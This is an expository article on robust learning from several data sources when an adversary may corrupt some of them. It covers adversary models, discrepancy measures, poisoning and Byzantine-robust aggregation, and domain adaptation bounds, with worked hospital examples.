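# Learning from several data sources when an adversary controls some of them

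## Background: training one model on data from many sources

Robust multisource learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies how to train one predictor on datasets from several sources when some of those datasets may be wrong. The learner does not know in advance which ones are wrong.

Suppose a chain of ten hospitals wants to train a classifier that predicts, from a patient's record at discharge, whether the patient will return within a month. Each hospital sends 10,000 past records, each labeled with whether the patient returned. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) gives large hospital chains and political analysis firms as examples of this setting, since both may receive records from many locations or from outside data vendors.

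Several things can go wrong with one hospital's file. The hospital may treat mostly children, so its records are accurate but describe the wrong patients. Its clerks may enter weights in pounds while the other nine hospitals use kilograms. It may carelessly label patients "did not return" when they went back to a different hospital. Or somebody may falsify the file on purpose, perhaps because the hospital's funding depends on a low return rate. The learner has only the ten files, with no record of which of these things happened to each one.

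A source is a party or channel that supplies one dataset, which the learner can tell apart from the other datasets. Let N be the number of sources and m the number of samples in each, so that here N = 10 and m = 10,000. The target distribution is the distribution of the cases on which the chain will use the predictor, which are future discharges with their true outcomes. A predictor is a function that takes a record and returns a label, and the hypothesis class H is the set of predictors from which the learner chooses. One simple class consists of weighted scores, which multiply each measurement by a weight, add the results, and predict "will return" if the total passes a threshold. Each such predictor is called a halfspace because it divides the space of records in two with a flat boundary.

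The risk of a predictor h, written R(h), is the probability that h mislabels a fresh case from the target distribution. Nobody can observe it directly, but the learner can observe the empirical risk on a dataset S, which is the fraction of records in S that h mislabels. Excess risk is the learned predictor's risk minus the risk of the best predictor in H. A predictor with small excess risk can still be poor. If no weighted score forecasts returns well, the learner can at best match a poor predictor.

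### What a clean sample can guarantee

The standard learning rule, empirical risk minimisation, picks the predictor with the fewest mistakes on the training data. If a single predictor is fixed before the data arrive, the law of large numbers ensures that its error on a large sample comes close to its true risk. But the learner searches the whole class H after seeing the data, and in a large class some bad predictors will fit the sample by luck. The learner therefore needs a stronger property, uniform convergence, which means that empirical risk is close to true risk for every predictor in H at once. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes this property as "what-you-see-is-what-you-get".

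The argument for the rule assumes uniform convergence, meaning that the gap between empirical and true risk is at most ε for every predictor in the class.

1. The chosen predictor's true risk is at most ε above its empirical risk.
2. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best predictor in H, because the rule picked the lowest.
3. The best predictor's empirical risk is at most ε above its true risk.

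The excess risk is therefore at most 2ε.

A class is PAC-learnable, short for "probably approximately correct", if some learner with enough samples can bring the excess risk below any tolerance ε > 0 with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ > 0. The number of samples needed must depend only on ε and δ, not on the distribution. "Approximately" refers to the tolerance ε, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

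Which classes qualify depends on how rich they are, usually measured by the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, some predictor in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can split three points (not all in a row) in every possible way, but no four points, so the VC dimension of halfspaces in the plane is three. With d measurements instead of two, it is d + 1. A class with few parameters can still be rich. Sterkenburg points out that the sine curves sin(ax) have only one adjustable number, a, but an infinite VC dimension. For predictors with two possible labels, *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) restates the central theorem of the field, that PAC-learnability, uniform convergence and finite VC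 dimension are equivalent.

The theorem also has a quantitative form. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, quote the classic bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in a class of VC dimension d satisfies

|true risk − empirical risk| ≤ c · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where c is a constant. The error thus shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, and halving it takes four times the data. Suppose the hospitals record 20 measurements per patient, so that d = 21, and set δ at 5%. The square root is then about 0.049 for one hospital's 10,000 records and about 0.015 for 100,000 records. The rate improves to roughly d·ln(m/d)/m for predictors that make no mistakes on the training data, but hospital data are rarely so obliging.

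Bounds of this type are often too loose to be useful for very rich classes, such as those of large neural networks, and Sterkenburg concedes that the advice to keep the class simple is hard to reconcile with deep learning. More importantly here, every step of the reasoning assumes that the training records are independent draws from the target distribution. A file from the children's hospital breaks that assumption even if nobody has falsified its records.

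### Pooling

The obvious way to learn from several sources is to pool them, which means merging them into one dataset without recording which source each example came from. If every source draws from the target distribution, pooling is the right choice, and keeping the sources separate has no benefit. The learner then has Nm samples instead of m, and the error falls by a factor of √N, which is a little over three for ten hospitals.

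If the ten files are the same size, a predictor's empirical risk on the pool is the average of its empirical risks on the files. With more records, this becomes a more precise estimate of the predictor's average risk over the sources, but when the sources differ, that average may not equal its risk on the target.

One bad file in ten can do more harm than its share suggests. Suppose ten hospitals each send 10,000 records, and 1% of patients have a rare condition that always brings them back within the month. The nine honest hospitals send 900 records of such patients in total. The tenth sends 1,000, all falsely marked "did not return". A learner that minimises mistakes on the pooled data, using a model class that can treat these patients separately, will be wrong about all of them. By filling its whole file with false records, the tenth hospital could do the same to any group that makes up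 less than a ninth of the other hospitals' patients. Larger files don't help if the proportions stay the same. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that no learner that starts by merging the sources is safe from this kind of attack. The remedy is to keep track of which hospital sent each record, so that the learner can detect that nine of the ten files agree about the condition.

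Pooling data can bring little benefit, or even make a model worse, when every source is honest. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) names the problem facing a hospital that has used all its own records and must decide whether adding another source would improve its model or harm it. In the experiments of *When More is Less* (2023), adding a second hospital's data often lowered accuracy on the group of patients for whom the model performed worst, even when the added data came from the hospital where the model was tested. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports that training on several hospitals' records together brought only modest gains over training on one hospital's complete data, and that sites with few records of their own benefited most clearly. Pooling yields the √N improvement when the sources are alike, but real hospitals often differ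 too much to achieve it.

### Measuring how far two datasets differ

To do better than pooling, the learner needs a way to compare files. The comparison that matters for training is whether two datasets would rate the same predictors differently. Discrepancy measures this. It is the largest difference, over all predictors in the class, between a predictor's error on one dataset and its error on the other:

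disc(S₁, S₂) = max over h in H of |R₁(h) − R₂(h)|

where R₁(h) and R₂(h) are the empirical risks of h on S₁ and S₂. (For infinite classes the maximum becomes a supremum.)

Suppose two files cover the same 100 patients, but every label in the second is the opposite of the label in the first. A predictor that makes no mistakes on the first file is wrong about every patient in the second. If H contains such a predictor, the discrepancy is 1, the largest possible value. If the best predictor in H errs on 10 patients in the first file, it errs on 90 in the second, and the discrepancy is 0.8, provided that no predictor in H makes more than 90 mistakes on the first file.

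Now let the two files differ in the labels of only two patients, or 2%. Changing two labels changes any predictor's number of mistakes by at most two, so the discrepancy is at most 0.02. It equals 0.02 if some predictor in H agrees with the first file on both patients. By the same three steps as before, with the discrepancy in place of ε, the predictor that is best on the first file has an error on the second file that is at most 0.04 above the lowest achievable there. This bound holds whether the two changed labels are typing errors or forgeries.

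The discrepancy can be computed by training a classifier, without searching through every predictor in the class. Iofinova and colleagues take this method from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). The method is to flip all the labels in the second file, merge it with the first, and train a classifier on the union. A predictor does well on the union exactly when it is right about the first file and wrong about the second file's original labels. If the files are the same size and the class contains the opposite of each of its predictors, the discrepancy is 1 minus twice the lowest error on the union.

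In the small example, when the labels are opposite, flipping the second file's labels turns it into a copy of the first. A perfect predictor then has error 0 on the union, and the discrepancy is 1. When the files differ in two labels, flipping leaves 98 patients who appear twice with contradictory labels. Every predictor gets one of each pair wrong, so the lowest possible error is 98 mistakes in 200 records, or 0.49, and the discrepancy is 1 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.02. For realistic classes, finding the minimum error is computationally intractable, so Iofinova and colleagues train an ordinary classifier instead. Imperfect training can only make the estimated discrepancy smaller than the true one.

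"Discrepancy" also has a second meaning in the literature. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced "discrepancy distance", which uses no labels and compares how often two predictors disagree with each other on each dataset. This distance is zero for the two files with opposite labels, because the patients are the same. It is useful when the target data have no labels, but it would miss even a forgery as crude as flipping every label. From here on, discrepancy always means the version with labels.

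Total variation is a more familiar distance than the discrepancy, but it cannot be estimated reliably from samples for arbitrary distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It needs no hypothesis class, and a small total variation guarantees a small discrepancy. However, two samples drawn from the same continuous distribution will almost surely have no record in common. The event "this record is in the first sample" then has frequency 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second, so the total variation between the samples is 1, the maximum. Other estimators also fail in the worst case. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (2017) recalls an older negative result about the lowest error that any classifier could reach in telling two equally likely classes apart, a quantity that total variation determines exactly. For every sample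 size and every estimator of this error, some pair of distributions makes the estimate wrong by almost 1/4 on average.

Ben-David, Gehrke and Kifer (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, add that total variation is too sensitive even where one can estimate it. Two distributions can be far apart in total variation while differing only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5, a difference that wouldn't matter to a hospital. They therefore compare probabilities only on a chosen family of events. Discrepancy is a distance of this kind, in which each event is the set of labelled cases that one predictor in H gets wrong.

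The proof bounds the chance that the samples misjudge the distance by more than ε. The bound is the number of ways the family can divide 2m points, multiplied by a term that shrinks exponentially in m. If the family includes every event, that number is 2 to the power 2m, which grows faster than the other term shrinks, so the bound is useless. If the family has VC dimension d, the number grows only about as fast as (2m) to the power d, so the bound approaches zero as m grows. Two large samples from the same distribution will then have a discrepancy close to zero. But if the class is rich enough to memorise both files, discrepancy has the same problem as total variation, and honest hospitals will appear dishonest.

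With a suitable class, the chain can detect that the tenth hospital's file differs from the other nine, but it must still decide how to handle that file. One approach is to assume nothing about the bad sources, rely only on having enough untouched ones among the ten, and require a guarantee that holds whatever the rest contain. This may waste accurate records if the odd file comes from a children's hospital. The other approach is to model how the file differs from the target, as domain adaptation and noise correction do, and use that model to keep learning from the file. A forger can exploit this by falsifying records in a way that doesn't fit the model.

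## The case for assuming nothing about the bad sources

A guarantee that holds whatever a forger does must first specify exactly what the forger is allowed to do. Computer scientists call the forger the adversary. The mathematics does not depend on motive, so a careless clerk and a criminal who produce the same file count as the same adversary.

### What the adversary may do

The model has four steps.

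1. Each of the N sources draws m labelled examples independently from the target distribution. Call the original file of source i S′ᵢ.
2. The adversary reads all N files, including those it cannot change. It may also know the target distribution and the algorithm that the learner is going to run.
3. The adversary hands over N files, S₁ to S_N. For every source i in the preserved set G, Sᵢ = S′ᵢ. For every other source, Sᵢ is arbitrary.
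4. The learner receives the N files, but not G, and chooses a predictor. Fresh cases from the target distribution, which the adversary cannot touch, determine the predictor's risk.

Formally, the adversary is a function from collections of N files to collections of N files, and the condition on G is its only restriction. Iofinova and colleagues also let the adversary make random choices, and they let each clean source draw from its own distribution, as long as that distribution lies within η of the target in total variation.

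Because the corruption is arbitrary, a corrupted file need not be a sample from any distribution. The forger can copy the 10,000 records of a clean hospital and reverse every label, so that the two files cancel out when pooled. Each forged record then depends on a record in the clean file, so laws about independent draws don't apply to it. Corrupted sources may also collude. Three hospitals can submit files that agree on the same falsehood, such as that patients with a certain condition never come back. A learner that accepted any file resembling two others would accept all three.

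Konstantinov and colleagues turn this into a definition of success. A class H is multi-source PAC-learnable if there is one learner L with the following property. For every tolerance ε and every δ, once m is large enough, and for every set G that contains more than half of the sources, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the original files S′ satisfy

R(L(A(S′))) ≤ min over h in H of R(h) + ε, for every adversary A that leaves G unchanged.

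Here A(S′) stands for the files after the adversary's changes, and L(A(S′)) for the predictor that the learner chooses from them.

In this definition, the learner must commit to one algorithm before the adversary designs its forgeries, which it may tailor to that algorithm. The same algorithm must work for every G, so it cannot contain a hint about which hospitals to trust. If we could choose a different algorithm for each adversary, the task would be trivial, because each algorithm could be written to ignore the hospitals that sent false files.

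The words "for every adversary" are also inside the probability statement, so the 1 − δ covers only the random draw in step 1. If the original files are reasonably typical, no rewriting of the corrupted ones can push the excess risk above ε, so nobody has to estimate how likely a given forgery is.

The model does make assumptions about the good sources. More than half of all the sources must be clean, meaning that their data is drawn from the target distribution or close to it. If all ten hospitals run the same software, and the software misses every patient who returns to a different hospital, G is empty and the guarantee does not apply.

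### Who chooses the corrupted sources, and when

The definition above describes a fixed-set adversary, which controls a set of sources fixed before any data exists. For example, hackers who have broken into three hospitals can read everything but can alter only those three hospitals' files, in any way they like. A flexible-set adversary reads all the files first and then picks which N − k of them to overwrite. This could be an employee at the chain's headquarters with access to every file and time to alter three. In both cases, α = (N − k)/N is the fraction of corrupted sources.

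The flexible-set adversary is strictly stronger, because it can do damage just by choosing which data to remove. Suppose ten sources each flip a fair coin 100 times, and the learner wants to estimate the chance of heads. The adversary may overwrite three of the sources.

If the adversary's three sources are fixed in advance, the other seven hold 700 ordinary flips, and their share of heads will typically miss 50% by about 1.9 percentage points in either direction. A flexible-set adversary looks at the data before choosing which three sources to overwrite. The three with the most heads will usually have around 58, 55 and 53, and if it overwrites those, the remaining seven average about 47.7 heads each. These 700 flips are unaltered, but as a group they no longer look like flips of a fair coin. The adversary can also give the three overwritten sources 47 or 48 heads each, so that all ten suggest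 a coin that slightly favours tails.

Collecting more flips from each source shrinks this bias, but adding more sources does not. With 10,000 flips per source instead of 100, the seven remaining sources average only about 0.2 percentage points below 50% heads. Now suppose there are 1,000 sources of 100 flips each, and the adversary overwrites the 300 with the most heads. The other 700 average about 47.5% heads, while chance alone would move the average of 70,000 fair flips by only about 0.2 points.

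Long files help because of uniform convergence. If m is large enough, then with high probability all ten original files give nearly the right risk for every predictor in the class. Any seven of them then do too, no matter who picks them. Konstantinov and colleagues accordingly prove that the same learner withstands both kinds of adversary, with a slightly weaker error bound against the flexible-set adversary.

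Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, had studied a weaker opponent. It can pick any distribution for a source, but the source's file is then drawn at random from that distribution. In the coin example, this opponent can swap a fair coin for a biased one, but it cannot arrange for exactly 47 heads or look at the other sources' flips before choosing its own. Every file is therefore a random sample from some distribution. If the file is large, the learner can estimate how far that distribution is from the target by comparing the file with a small trusted sample. Konstantinov and Lampert assume the learner has such a sample, so they need no limit on the number of corrupted sources.

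This weaker model covers the children's hospital and the clerks who enter weights in pounds, but it does not cover a hospital that copies its neighbour's records with the labels reversed, because the copied file depends on the neighbour's sample.

### What an adversary gains by looking first

Most research on this question concerns a single dataset, where the adversary corrupts a fraction of the examples rather than whole sources. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before deciding what to change, while an oblivious adversary must decide beforehand, so in effect it changes the distribution the learner samples from.

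Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that the two kinds of adversary differ only by a polynomial factor in the sample size, for every type of corruption. To make a learner that withstands the oblivious adversary with n examples also withstand the adaptive one, they collect a much larger sample and run the learner on n examples picked from it at random. The adaptive adversary has to make its changes before it knows which examples the learner will use, so it cannot tailor them to the final selection.

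The larger sample that the recipe requires must grow as n⁴, multiplied by the square of the logarithm of the number of values that the adversary could substitute for an example. For n = 100, the first factor alone is 100 million. Blanc and Valiant also show that some increase is unavoidable. In their example, the learner has to estimate the size of an unknown subset of M possible values from examples drawn uniformly from that subset, and the adversary may delete examples. Roughly √M examples are enough against an oblivious adversary, but the learner needs roughly M against an adaptive one. This is because a learner with a small sample has to estimate the subset's size mainly from repeated values, and an adversary that can see the sample can delete the repeats.

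The logarithm in the recipe also matters, because it is infinite when the number of possible values is infinite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) use this to construct a class of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious adversary adds false examples, but that no learner can estimate, with any amount of data, when the adversary is adaptive and sees the sample first. They call the problem "somewhat contrived". For the much simpler task of deciding which of two distributions produced a sample, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that adaptive corruption is essentially no stronger than oblivious corruption.

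These results compare adversaries that see the data with adversaries that do not. The fixed-set and flexible-set adversaries both see everything, but they differ in who selects the targets. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest parallel comparison for a single dataset. Chance decides which examples the adversary may replace under malicious noise, whereas under nasty noise the adversary reads the whole dataset and picks them itself.

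If computing time is no object, the choice of targets matters by a factor of about two. With 10% of the examples corrupted, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is about 11% under malicious noise and 20% under nasty noise, at least for learners that output a deterministic predictor. For learners that have to run in a reasonable time, the answer depends on what they know about the inputs:

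- If the learner must cope with every possible distribution of inputs, nasty noise is hardly worse. Blanc and colleagues show how to convert any efficient learner for malicious noise into an efficient one for nasty noise, at the price of an error that grows by roughly the noise rate.
- If the learner only has to handle one known distribution, the gap can be as large as one likes. For any ratio r there is a class that an efficient algorithm learns well at some rate of malicious noise, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy when the rate of nasty noise is r times lower.

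The second result rests on a standard cryptographic assumption, and its proof builds the class out of cryptographic functions, so it shows what is possible rather than what is typical. Blanc and colleagues also find that the gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output does not change when someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels. Against such an algorithm, an adversary can in effect delete an example by adding the same input with the opposite label, but needs a second insertion to put a false example in its place.

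An adversary that sees the clean data can do harm even if it only adds correctly labelled examples. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) shows this for the one-inclusion graph algorithm, a well-known method whose error rate is normally within a factor of two of the best possible. If the adversary reads n clean examples and then adds n of its own, the algorithm's expected error can be 1/4 however large n is, even for a class of VC dimension 1. The algorithm keeps its usual guarantee if the adversary must choose its additions without seeing the clean examples. Its analysis relies on all the examples being interchangeable, and they no longer are when the additions depend on the clean sample.

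Larsen and colleagues also prove that empirical risk minimisation keeps its ordinary guarantee however many points the adversary adds. The true rule makes no mistakes on correctly labelled data, so the adversary cannot raise its empirical error, and by uniform convergence any predictor far from the true rule makes errors on the clean examples. The multi-source guarantee of Konstantinov and colleagues also relies on uniform convergence of the clean files and assumes nothing about the content of the corrupted data.

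Blanc and Valiant's method is of little use to the hospital chain. To weaken an adversary that picks which sources to corrupt, the chain would have to treat each hospital as a single example, collect files from thousands of hospitals and keep a random few, but it has only ten hospitals. Its protection against a flexible-set adversary comes instead from the length of its files.

### Why plan for the worst

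Those who favour the worst-case model give three reasons for planning for an omniscient adversary, even though most bad data is accidental.

Iofinova and colleagues stress that the model includes sampling bias, data entry errors, label noise and deliberate poisoning as special cases, because it puts no restriction on the changes. Researchers would otherwise have to study these problems one at a time. Each is a function from files to files, so a theorem about all such functions applies to it. The theorem also applies to mixtures, such as one hospital with the wrong patients, another with the wrong units and a third with forged labels. A learner built to correct label noise would need additional methods for the other two problems.

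The second reason is that, as Iofinova and colleagues argue, one does not know in practice what kind of data problem will occur. They therefore tested their method, FLEA, against eleven adversaries and reported its lowest accuracy against any of them, since a system in use has to cope with whichever problem occurs. They also point out that many of these manipulations could happen by accident. One adversary shuffles the gender entries among the records of a file, as an employee might by sorting one column of a spreadsheet and forgetting the others. Another replaces each label with the person's gender, which could also happen if an import script read the wrong column.

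The third reason applies where there is a real opponent, who can study a defence and look for what it leaves out. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, did this with the common precaution of deleting unusual-looking examples before training, on the assumption that bad examples look unusual. These filters stopped many older attacks that were not designed to evade them, so they would have seemed safe to anyone who tested them only against those attacks. Koh and colleagues designed attacks to pass the filters. By adding only 3% of poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

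*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that attacks designed to be inconspicuous get past existing defences for regression models even when the attacker does not know which defence the victim uses. It also reports that some defended models did worse than an undefended one.

Tests of this kind can show that a defence fails, but showing that it works requires a proof that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Researchers who study poisoning call this certified robustness, which *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) describes as a proof that the worst-case impact of any poisoning strategy stays below a certain bound. The multi-source definition requires this type of proof for an adversary who controls whole sources.

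### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The main objection is that real faults are milder than the model allows, and that protecting against imaginary ones reduces accuracy. Researchers have debated this most fully for distributed learning, where the hospitals don't share their records. Each hospital instead uses its records to compute a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change the model to fit those records better. A central server averages the gradients, adjusts the model and repeats the process. The worst case is called Byzantine failure, in which a corrupted participant may send any numbers, even ones that no dataset could produce. To defend against it, the server replaces the average with a robust aggregator, such as a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

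Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, call robust aggregators "too conservative" for label poisoning, a weaker and more common threat. In label poisoning, a corrupted participant follows the procedure correctly but trains on wrong labels, as when some users of a company's email system mark spam as legitimate. Peng and colleagues prove that if the honest participants' data differ enough, the plain average has a better error bound than the leading robust aggregators, and no method can improve on that bound by more than a constant factor.

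A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose nine hospitals are honest, and for one parameter of the model eight of them send the value 1 and the children's hospital sends 10. The honest average is 2. The tenth hospital has some wrong labels and sends 3. The plain average of all ten is 2.1, which is close to the honest average. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values discards the children's hospital's 10 and gives 1.25. If the tenth hospital sends 1,000 instead, the plain average rises to 101.8, while the trimmed mean is 2.125.

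The outcome therefore depends on how far a corrupted source's gradient can be from the honest average. Peng and colleagues assume that this distance is at most A, so a fraction α of corrupted sources can shift the plain average by at most αA. They prove that such a bound exists for label poisoning in softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, and support it with experiments for neural networks.

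Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, reach the opposite verdict. They ask whether defending against Byzantine failure is "an overkill" if the real threat is only bad data. They concede that truly arbitrary behaviour may be largely fictitious, since a real participant sees only its own corner of the system. They then prove that even if corrupted participants follow the procedure and merely hold bad data, no method of this gradient-based type can avoid an error of the order of

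α · ζ² / μ

where ζ² limits how much the honest sources' gradients differ from their average, and μ describes how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one. A method based on the trimmed mean reaches the same order of error against full Byzantine failure. The stronger protection therefore costs at most a constant factor in final error.

The two results are compatible. Farhadkhani and colleagues let the bad data be anything, so its influence has no limit, whereas Peng and colleagues assume that only labels are corrupted and that their influence is at most A. Worst-case protection performs almost as well as protection against arbitrary bad data, but it can perform worse than a method that relies, correctly, on a small A. The objection therefore holds only for someone who knows something about the bad sources. Honest mistakes can also be severe. If a hospital accidentally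 enters weights in grams instead of kilograms, its gradient can be far larger than that of a forger who only changes labels.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also address a simplification in the multi-source model, which treats each file as either untouched or entirely in the adversary's hands. Real files usually contain a few errors even when the hospital is careful. If b of the m records in every source are corruptible, in addition to the fraction α of sources that are wholly corrupted, the unavoidable error becomes of the order of

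α · ζ² / μ + (b/m) · σ² / μ

where σ² limits how much the gradients of single records vary within one source. The same robust approach still achieves it. When hospitals differ a lot from each other, the first term dominates, so a given amount of bad data does more harm if it fills whole files than if it lies scattered among all of them.

In theory, protecting against bad sources sacrifices little accuracy when there are none. The learner of Konstantinov and colleagues does not need to know α, and if every source is clean, its error bound shrinks at the same rate as for ordinary learning from all Nm examples.

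Iofinova and colleagues tested this approach in practice against several adversaries, including one that changes nothing. They used five sources, up to two of which could be corrupted, and combined FLEA with a learner also designed to treat men and women alike. On census data from about 49,000 people, its average accuracy was at least 70.2% against every adversary. A learner trained only on the three sources known to be clean reached 70.3%. On a credit dataset of only 1,000 people, the corresponding figures were 65.9% and 67.3%.

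If all five sources are clean, however, it is fairer to compare FLEA with a learner that uses all five. With the settings that Iofinova and colleagues recommend, FLEA keeps only three sources even when the other two are clean. By the square-root rule, this makes the sampling error about 1.3 times what it would be with all five. The larger error hardly affected the results in these experiments, where the methods rarely gained anything from additional clean sources, but it would matter to a chain of hospitals with few records each.

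## The case for modelling how the data went bad

If a hospital chain knows that one of its files comes from a children's hospital, or that the clerks at another hospital miss three returns in ten, it can often correct for the fault and keep the file. A chain that assumes nothing about its bad files cannot use this knowledge. Domain adaptation theory explains how to correct for data from the wrong population, and the theory of label-noise correction does the same for wrong labels. Both assume something about how the training data relate to the target distribution, and their guarantees hold if that assumption is true.

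### Learning about one population from another

In the standard domain adaptation problem, the learner has plenty of labelled data from a source distribution, but only unlabelled data, or a handful of labels, from the target. Suppose the chain opens an eleventh hospital. After two weeks it has thousands of discharge records but no outcomes, since nobody yet knows which patients will return within the month. An older hospital has 10,000 records with outcomes. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) give the example of a spam filter trained on someone's work email and then used on their home computer, where it may mistake personal messages for spam. The task is the same, but the mix of messages is different.

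Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, whose method for computing the discrepancy appeared earlier, proved the founding result of this theory. Leaving sampling error aside, every predictor h in the class H satisfies

R_target(h) ≤ R_source(h) + div + λ

- R_source(h) is the predictor's error at the old hospital, which the learner can estimate from the labelled records.
- The divergence, div, is the label-free distance described earlier, the largest gap between the two hospitals in how often two predictors in H disagree.
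- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single predictor in H achieves. Call that predictor h*, the best joint predictor.

The proof takes three steps.

1. If h is wrong about a patient at the new hospital, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target patients on whom h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most div higher than the corresponding share at the old hospital.
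3. When h and h* disagree about a patient at the old hospital, one of them is wrong. So they disagree there at most as often as their two source errors added together.

λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, and the other two terms are the source error of h and the divergence.

Suppose a blood test sorts patients into low, middle and high bands. Let H contain four rules, which predict a return for nobody, for only the high band, for the middle and high bands, or for everybody. The old hospital has 50% of its patients in the low band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high. The new hospital has 40%, 30% and 30%. At both hospitals, 98% of high-band patients return, and 2% of the others do.

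The rule that flags only the high band misclassifies 2% of patients at each hospital. It is also the best joint predictor, so λ = 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. Any two rules disagree about one band or several adjacent ones, and the share of patients in those bands differs between the hospitals by at most 10 percentage points, so div = 0.1. The theorem therefore bounds the error at 0.02 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.16, or 16%, when the true error is 2%.

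Now suppose the new hospital discharges middle-band patients too early, and 98% of them return. The rule that flags only the high band is now wrong about 31% of the new hospital's patients. No rule in H is accurate at both hospitals, so λ rises to about 0.33 and the bound to about 0.45. But the new hospital's blood tests are the same as before, so its unlabelled records don't show the change.

The learner can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. The main difficulty with the bound is that the learner cannot estimate λ without outcomes from the new hospital. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that a learner with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source predictor.

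The bound is also loose. With finite samples it has an extra term for the error in estimating the divergence. For halfspaces on 20 measurements, with 10,000 unlabelled records from each hospital and 95% confidence, that term alone is about 0.8. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested the theory by classifying Amazon reviews of five types of product as favourable or unfavourable. They left λ out of the bound because words of praise and complaint are much the same for every product. For two of the types, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, so the bound was useless for predicting the error. But classifiers trained on product types further from the target did have higher error, as the bound suggests.

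If the new hospital has a few labelled records, the learner can minimise a weighted average of the errors on the two datasets. The best weight for the old records depends on A, the sum of the divergence and λ. If the new hospital has at least d/A² labelled records, where d is the VC dimension, the bound is lowest when the learner ignores the old hospital, even if it has infinitely many records. More old records reduce the sampling error but not the bias from using the wrong population. With values chosen to resemble the review data, d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled reviews.

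### Reweighting the records

Researchers in domain adaptation often assume covariate shift, meaning that patients with the same record have the same chance of returning at both hospitals and only the mix of patients differs. The usual remedy is importance weighting, in which the learner weights each source record in proportion to how much more common that kind of patient is in the target than in the source.

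Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients at the old hospital are young and 100 are old, while the new hospital has equal numbers of each. Each young patient's record then gets a weight of 50/90, or 5/9, and each old patient's record a weight of 50/10, or 5. The learner has to choose between two predictors:

| | Mistakes on 900 young | Mistakes on 100 old | Total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 45 | 40 | 85 | 225 |
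| Predictor B | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Without weights, the learner picks A, which makes fewer mistakes at the old hospital. At the new hospital, A would be wrong for 22.5% of patients and B for 10%, as the weighted totals indicate. By using the weights, the learner can find the better predictor without any outcomes from the new hospital.

The weights make the estimate noisier, because a few records now have a large influence on it. By the usual formula for effective sample size, these 1,000 records are equivalent to about 360 from the new hospital. If the old hospital had only ten old patients, each would count 50 times, and the 1,000 records would be equivalent to about 40. If it had no old patients, weighting could not make up for their absence. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that such gaps in coverage are typical of high-dimensional problems.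 With 20 measurements per patient, many of the new hospital's patients will have no close match at the old one.

A popular alternative to weighting is to transform the records so that the two hospitals' patients look alike, then train a predictor on the transformed records. Zhao and colleagues prove in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* that this must cause errors when the share of each label differs between source and target. Suppose 10% of patients return at the old hospital and 30% at the new one. If the transformed records have the same distribution at both, any predictor that uses them flags the same share of patients at each. Whatever that share is, the predictor's error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 20%. For example, if it flags 10% of patients, it is wrong about at least 20% of those at the new hospital.

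### Which assumptions are enough

The methods so far rely on three assumptions: a small divergence, a small λ and covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, worked out which pairs of them suffice when the learner has no target labels:

| Assumptions | Enough? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, even for a learner that trains on the source and ignores the target |
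| Small divergence and covariate shift | No, for any learner |
| Small λ and covariate shift | No, for any learner |

Covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions, and if both of them hold it is not needed.

To see why a small divergence and covariate shift are not enough, suppose that the old hospital's blood pressure monitors show only odd numbers and the new hospital's only even ones. The predictors in H are cut-offs, which give one answer below a certain reading and the other above it. Two cut-offs disagree about the patients whose readings lie between them. Since odd and even readings alternate, almost the same share of patients lies between any two cut-offs at both hospitals. The divergence is therefore close to zero, and a finer scale makes it arbitrarily small. Covariate shift also holds, because no reading occurs at both hospitals, so none can have two different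 return rates.

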